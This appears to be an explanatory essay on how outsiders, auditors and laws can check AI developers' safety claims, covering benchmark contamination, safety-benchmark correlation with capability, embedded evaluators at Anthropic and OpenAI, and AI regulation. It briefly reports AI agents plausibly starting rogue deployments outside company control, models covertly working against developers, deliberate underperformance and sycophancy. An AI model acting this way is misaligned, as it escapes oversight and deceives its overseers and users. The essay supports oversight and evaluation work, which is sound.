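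If a developer publishes both the base model and the finished chatbot, testers can compare them to see what post-training changed. For example, the base model might refuse 5 of 100 dangerous requests and the chatbot 90. Testers can also give both models multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. If both do well, the chatbot still has the knowledge, and someone who removes its refusals can use it. If both do badly on those questions but well on ordinary biology, the developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data.

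Post-training can also make a model worse. Ren and colleagues compared base and chat models on calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The chat models' calibration error was 11.5% higher on average. A developer that reported only the improvements from post-training would hide changes like this.

This comparison can't show who did the safety training, because a chatbot may have inherited its refusals from another company's model. The developer can also manipulate the comparison by choosing which base model to publish. A base model already trained on thousands of chatbot conversations is a poor baseline for measuring what post-training added.

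Finally, testers can use private questions. A model may have seen a public test during training and remember the answers. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in some code to reach a hidden piece of text. If the solution was in the training data, the model can repeat it without finding the flaw itself. If the model can search the web, it may find someone else's solution. Cutting off the internet prevents this but makes the test less like a real attack.

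If a model scores much higher on public questions than on equally difficult private ones, that suggests the developer trained it on the public ones, perhaps by accident. This is one reason evaluators such as CAISI, which tested Kimi K3 on both public and private benchmarks, don't rely on public tests alone. However, a tester who sends private questions to a company's service reveals them to the company. If the model's weights are open, testers can avoid this by running it on their own computers.

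Readers also have to trust the people who wrote the private questions. Testers can reduce this reliance on trust by publishing a few examples immediately and the full set once they have replaced it. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before testing, so that readers can later check that nobody swapped them after seeing the results.

### Does a safety benchmark measure safety?

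A model can score well on a safety benchmark because it is safe, because it is generally capable, or because the benchmark is poor. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks in universities and companies. Those in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on user logs, feedback and attacks by testers rather than published benchmarks. One interviewee thought companies often promoted such benchmarks for public relations. Another, who had worked with mental health specialists, said even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Five people are too few to represent the industry, but their doubts are a good reason to ask what a published score measures.

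In 2024, Ren and colleagues proposed a way to detect one common problem, which is a benchmark that mostly measures general ability. They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column so that no test counted more because of its units. They then found the combination of tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component or $PC_1$, and used it to give each model a single score:

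$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models' results. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model from Mistral, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

The researchers then ranked the same models by their scores on a safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. With no ties, the formula is

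$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if five models have the same ranks on both lists except that the second and third swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 90%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
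| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of the ordinary capability tests was 67.5%. Scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench therefore correlated with general ability at least as strongly as ordinary capability tests correlated with one another. A follower could have improved all three scores by training a larger model. The MT-Bench result matters most for claims about RLHF, because developers use RLHF to produce answers that people prefer. A better score on this kind of "alignment" test is weak evidence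 that a model will refuse to help a poisoner.

More capable models scored worse on some safety benchmarks. They were more likely to echo the user's opinion and knew more about biological weapons. A developer that reported only TruthfulQA scores could therefore have presented a more dangerous model as a safer one.

Even the choice of formula can change the result. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that gives a confidence $c$ in each answer and is right a share $p$ of the time at that confidence, the average score is

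$$E[(p-c)^2] + E[p(1-p)]$$

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always says it is 95% sure, while another is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their first terms are zero. But the second term is 0.0475 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the less accurate model's score is about five times as bad. Among the chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated 95.5% with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used only the calibration error, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

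Leading developers have made this kind of mistake. BBQ tests for social bias with ambiguous questions, and includes questions whose answers are clear from the text as a check. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting scores on the clear questions as a safety measure, when those scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability. The choice was probably careless rather than deliberately misleading, but it still gives readers the wrong impression.

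The method is seriously limited because it measures the correlation between safety scores and capability in one group of models, and that correlation may not last. Newer models are usually more capable, and their developers may also have done more safety work. For instance, Anthropic and OpenAI make some of the most capable models, and they also made the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in 2026. Even a benchmark that measured resistance to attack perfectly could correlate with capability today because those companies invested in safeguards, and it would be a mistake to reject the benchmark for that reason.

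The sample was also small, with only 26 models. If the models were independent, the usual margin of error would be about 57% to 90% for the MT-Bench correlation and about −8% to 64% for the Discrim-Eval one. Many of the models belong to the same families, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. A correlation of 80% is still clearly different from one of −80%, but the true correlation behind Discrim-Eval's 33% might not be low.

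Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't guarantee quality either. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. Because the method compares one set of test scores with another, it also can't detect a model that behaves well in tests but badly with real users. *Safety Washing* is about that wider gap.

The correlations are now mainly of historical interest, since all the models are from 2024 or earlier. Someone judging a follower today would have to repeat the analysis with current models. Comparing the follower's safety score with those of other models of similar ability would also be more informative. If it scores 85 on a safety benchmark and similar models score about 84, its developer has little to take credit for. If they score about 60, the developer may have achieved something, and the private questions are a good way to check.

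### Limits of outside testing

Outside tests cannot show a company's intent. A follower's model may refuse only openly criminal requests because the company wanted to look safe with little effort, because it copied a weak dataset in good faith, or because it wanted to help security researchers. Rosenstock warns against treating every misleading signal as a hostile act, since a company may send one without meaning to communicate anything.

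Outsiders also can't assess work that a company keeps private. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the Chinese releases it reviewed, but the companies could have tested those models privately. The Future of Life Institute left out spending on protecting model weights from theft because companies rarely disclose it. It also reviewed dangerous-capability tests only for released models because it had too little information about those used only internally. A developer could test its public models well and still let its own staff use a more dangerous one with hardly any safeguards.

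Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a safety test influenced an AI company's decision. They may see a reassuring score followed by a release, but they can't see whether the company would have released the model anyway after an alarming score. Similarly, Spence pointed out that schooling and pay can follow the same pattern whether education makes people productive, only identifies productive people, or rations access to good jobs. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how productive people would have been with a different amount of schooling.

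## What can audits and laws reveal that public evidence cannot?

An evaluator working inside a company can look for evidence that a test result changed a decision, which outsiders almost never see. If a biology test went badly and managers postponed the launch two days later, the evaluator can probably find the reason in their messages. The records may also show whether managers fixed the launch date a month before anyone ran the test and never discussed the result.

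### What inside access adds

Training records are the most direct evidence of what a developer means by "we used RLHF". They can include the instructions given to raters, the number of comparisons about dangerous requests, and the weight given to safety in the reward. They may also show whether the model learned its refusals from another company's chatbot. Test logs include results the developer left out of its model card. If it ran a safety test nine times and published only the best score, the logs should contain the other eight.

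Staff can explain what the records leave out. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automating research, because the model couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6 to be informative, so this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Outsiders can see that the sample was small, but an auditor with access to those employees could also ask what they had tried the model on and whether they felt free to give an unwelcome answer.

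METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's original report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. For a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of the company's August report and much other non-public data. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public report would have had much less basis for that second judgement.

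Inside access also lets evaluators study a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and evaluators cannot learn about those by questioning a chatbot.

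### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for such work, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's first results. Over eleven weeks, METR put in roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times. Its team took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

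OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that his company would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four partners. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot's access as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

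| Evaluator and host | Team and duration | Subject | A limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions | Staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
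| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's work at OpenAI will begin by examining misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will by contrast mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably compares Goodfire's role to contract work. That work may well make the models safer, but it is less useful to a customer who wants an independent opinion.

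Companies can severely limit what auditors publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible for details of how it trains its models. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was redacted. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the reasoning themselves.

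According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have been particularly useful for detecting adoption in name only, because outsiders have no other way to find out how much computing power a company uses for safety. A company that describes safety as a priority should be able to show roughly how much it uses.

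The restriction on what Apollo can publish from staff interviews matters most for questions of intent. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers had a safety test rerun until the model passed. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms protect OpenAI from unverified claims but leave a determined evaluator some room to signal that something is wrong.

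*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This makes sense for a security hole, which criminals could exploit if it were published before it was fixed, but less sense for a misleading sentence in a model card, which customers may be relying on.

Among the followers, Meta comes closest to these arrangements. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information than companies had given in earlier outside evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents used inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning copies running outside the company's control, but could not have made them very robust. Meta thus let an outsider examine a danger that a tester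 with only the released model could hardly have studied. However, it did not have METR staff working on its premises, as Anthropic later did.

The other followers, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, are much further behind and have not reported even ordinary outside testing before release. Lack of money is a weak excuse for refusing an evaluator like METR, whose stay at Anthropic took little more than half a year of one person's time and for which the company paid no fee. Fear of leaks is a better excuse, particularly for a Chinese company dealing with an American evaluator. Few people can do this work, and the leading laboratories are using many of them.

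### What the laws require

Laws can compel disclosure from companies that would never invite an evaluator in. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could fine their developers from August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

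Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, notes that the audit requirement starts a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the California and New York laws.

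| Rule | Who has the main duties | What they disclose | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above $10^{25}$ training operations | Safety framework and detailed model reports to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
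| California, SB 53 | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations with revenue over $500 million | Framework, a report with each new model, serious incidents | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Much the same; incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
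| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Much the same, plus a summary and redacted version of each audit | Independent auditor; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU Code contains the most demanding rules on testing. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include retraining the model and giving it tools and more computing time. They must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They must appoint independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. Before release, they must decide whether the risks are acceptable under criteria they set in advance. A developer that did all this would complete the four steps from citing a technique to acting on a result.

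But most of the evidence goes to the AI Office. The public gets summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. If Mistral has given the Office an excellent report on Mistral Large 4, a customer may never see it. Companies can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

California's SB 53 requires more public disclosure but has weaker requirements for testing. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, a duty the Midas Project alleges OpenAI breached. With each new model, the developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far it involved outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum standard for elicitation, so a developer could comply by following a framework that promises only weak tests.

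The EU can fine a company with $30 billion in annual turnover up to $900 million, while California can fine it at most $1 million for each violation, or about 0.003% of turnover. A fine as small as California's would hardly influence a release worth billions, but the embarrassment or a court order to hand over internal records might.

### Which followers do the thresholds miss?

The number of operations used to train a model is a crude substitute for how dangerous it is. Pre-training uses roughly

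$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens the model is trained on. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about $3.3\times10^{24}$. For Z.ai's GLM-5, with 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, the figure is about $6.8\times10^{24}$. These estimates leave out later reinforcement learning, but on pre-training alone both models are below the EU threshold and far below the American one.

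Mistral Large 4 probably falls between the EU and American compute thresholds. By a rough estimate, Mistral's 10-megawatt cluster would pass the EU threshold after six weeks of training but would need more than a year to reach the American threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, was already in this range, at $3.8\times10^{25}$. Meta now has far more computing power and easily exceeds the revenue limit, so it and xAI are the followers most likely to have the main duties under the American laws. Alibaba also exceeds the revenue limit, but it doesn't publish the training compute for its biggest models.

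Fast followers are especially likely to fall below a compute threshold, because copying published methods and training on other models' answers saves computing power. A follower might need $5\times10^{25}$ operations to match a model that took its original developer $2\times10^{26}$. The American laws would then treat the two models differently, although a criminal could do as much harm with either. Chae and colleagues similarly complain that rules requiring companies to disclose safety risks apply mainly to models above such thresholds and do not cover many open-weight models.

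As a partial remedy, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. Without that designation, a developer that releases the model's weights under a free licence must provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but does not have to run safety tests.

Enforcing these laws against foreign developers is a separate problem. The AI Act covers any developer that places a model on the EU market, so being based in China doesn't exempt DeepSeek or Alibaba. But a company without European offices or much European income could ignore a fine. The Commission could restrict sales of the model, which would matter to a company selling a service, but it couldn't retrieve weights that people had already downloaded. California's attorney general would have even less influence over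 a developer in Beijing. Chinese regulators have far more influence, and they already receive safety assessments before a public launch, though these mostly cover other risks.

### Can a safety claim be illegal?

Consumer law has no compute threshold, so it can reach small followers too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a commercial claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer that advertises that its model refuses 97% of dangerous requests without ever having measured this has broken that rule, even if the number turns out to be right.

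Authorities have used such laws against AI companies. In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. In 2025 it challenged Workado's claim that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate, when in testing it was 53% accurate on general text. Texas settled in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its medical AI made severe errors less than once in 100,000 outputs. Pieces denied wrongdoing. None of the three companies paid a fine, but each accepted restrictions on future claims, and breaking an FTC order can be expensive.

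All three cases concerned something specific that investigators could check, unlike the statement "we used RLHF". A developer can prove that statement true by producing its training code, so an investigator would have to show that customers understood something more, such as "this model won't help people make weapons", and that this further claim was false. American law allows this argument, since a statement can be misleading because of the overall impression it gives, even if it is literally true. The context would probably decide the case. In a technical report for researchers, the statement describes a training method, but if it is the whole answer to "Is it safe?" on a sales sheet for hospitals, it also implies that the model is safe.

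Competitors face the same difficulty. Under the Lanham Act, an American law on false advertising, a company that sues over a literally false claim generally doesn't have to prove that the claim fooled anyone. If the claim is true but misleading, the company usually needs evidence, such as a survey, that customers were misled. An experiment showing buyers the sentence about RLHF could supply some of that evidence.

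European law is a little more helpful, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers presentations that deceive consumers even when the information is factually correct. An amendment that began to apply in September 2026 also bans vague environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the seller can demonstrate excellent environmental performance. A similar rule for "safe" or "aligned" would deal with much of the problem, because the developer would have to supply the evidence. The rule would also need to cover business customers, who buy many of these models, because the directive protects only consumers.

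SB 53 has a narrower rule, written for AI, that forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models or about how they manage that risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption would probably protect a developer that tested its safeguards poorly and believed the results, but not one that knew its safeguards failed and advertised them anyway. An investigator would need the developer's internal records to tell the two apart.

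California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may show how well a court can reveal what public evidence cannot. The case concerns specific assurances about how the company ran its tests, so even a win for the state would not settle whether merely naming a technique can be deceptive.

### Keeping audits honest

An audit can become as empty as the claims it is supposed to check. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment on 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned about half to a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

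Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter. Independent measurements found that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if the auditors were falsifying them to protect their customers.

Under the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report. Because the experiment tested these changes as a package, it can't show how much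 each one contributed.

Who pays the auditor seems to matter outside Gujarat too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when they had visited the factory before. The study was not an experiment, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways.

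Illinois has adopted only part of this. An auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. But the developer still retains the auditor, and so presumably chooses and pays it. An auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even if it owns no shares in the developer.

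The auditors in the pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI have less of a financial conflict of interest, since METR took no fee from Anthropic and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, but they still depend on the companies for access. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Personal ties can also create conflicts. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had turned down a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

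A state could copy the Gujarat reforms fairly directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, an agency would assign auditors from an approved list, and a second team would repeat a random share of the tests. If the second team repeated one test in five, and an auditor had falsified ten results, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one was rechecked. The first auditor would also have to keep complete records of prompts, tools and the number of attempts, because two honest teams can get different scores from the same model.

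The harder problem is the standard the auditor uses. Gujarat's government set the limit on particulate matter, and an instrument could show whether a plant exceeded it, but an Illinois auditor will check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. If that framework requires only a single multiple-choice test on biology, an honest auditor could confirm that the developer complied even though the model would still help someone make a biological weapon.
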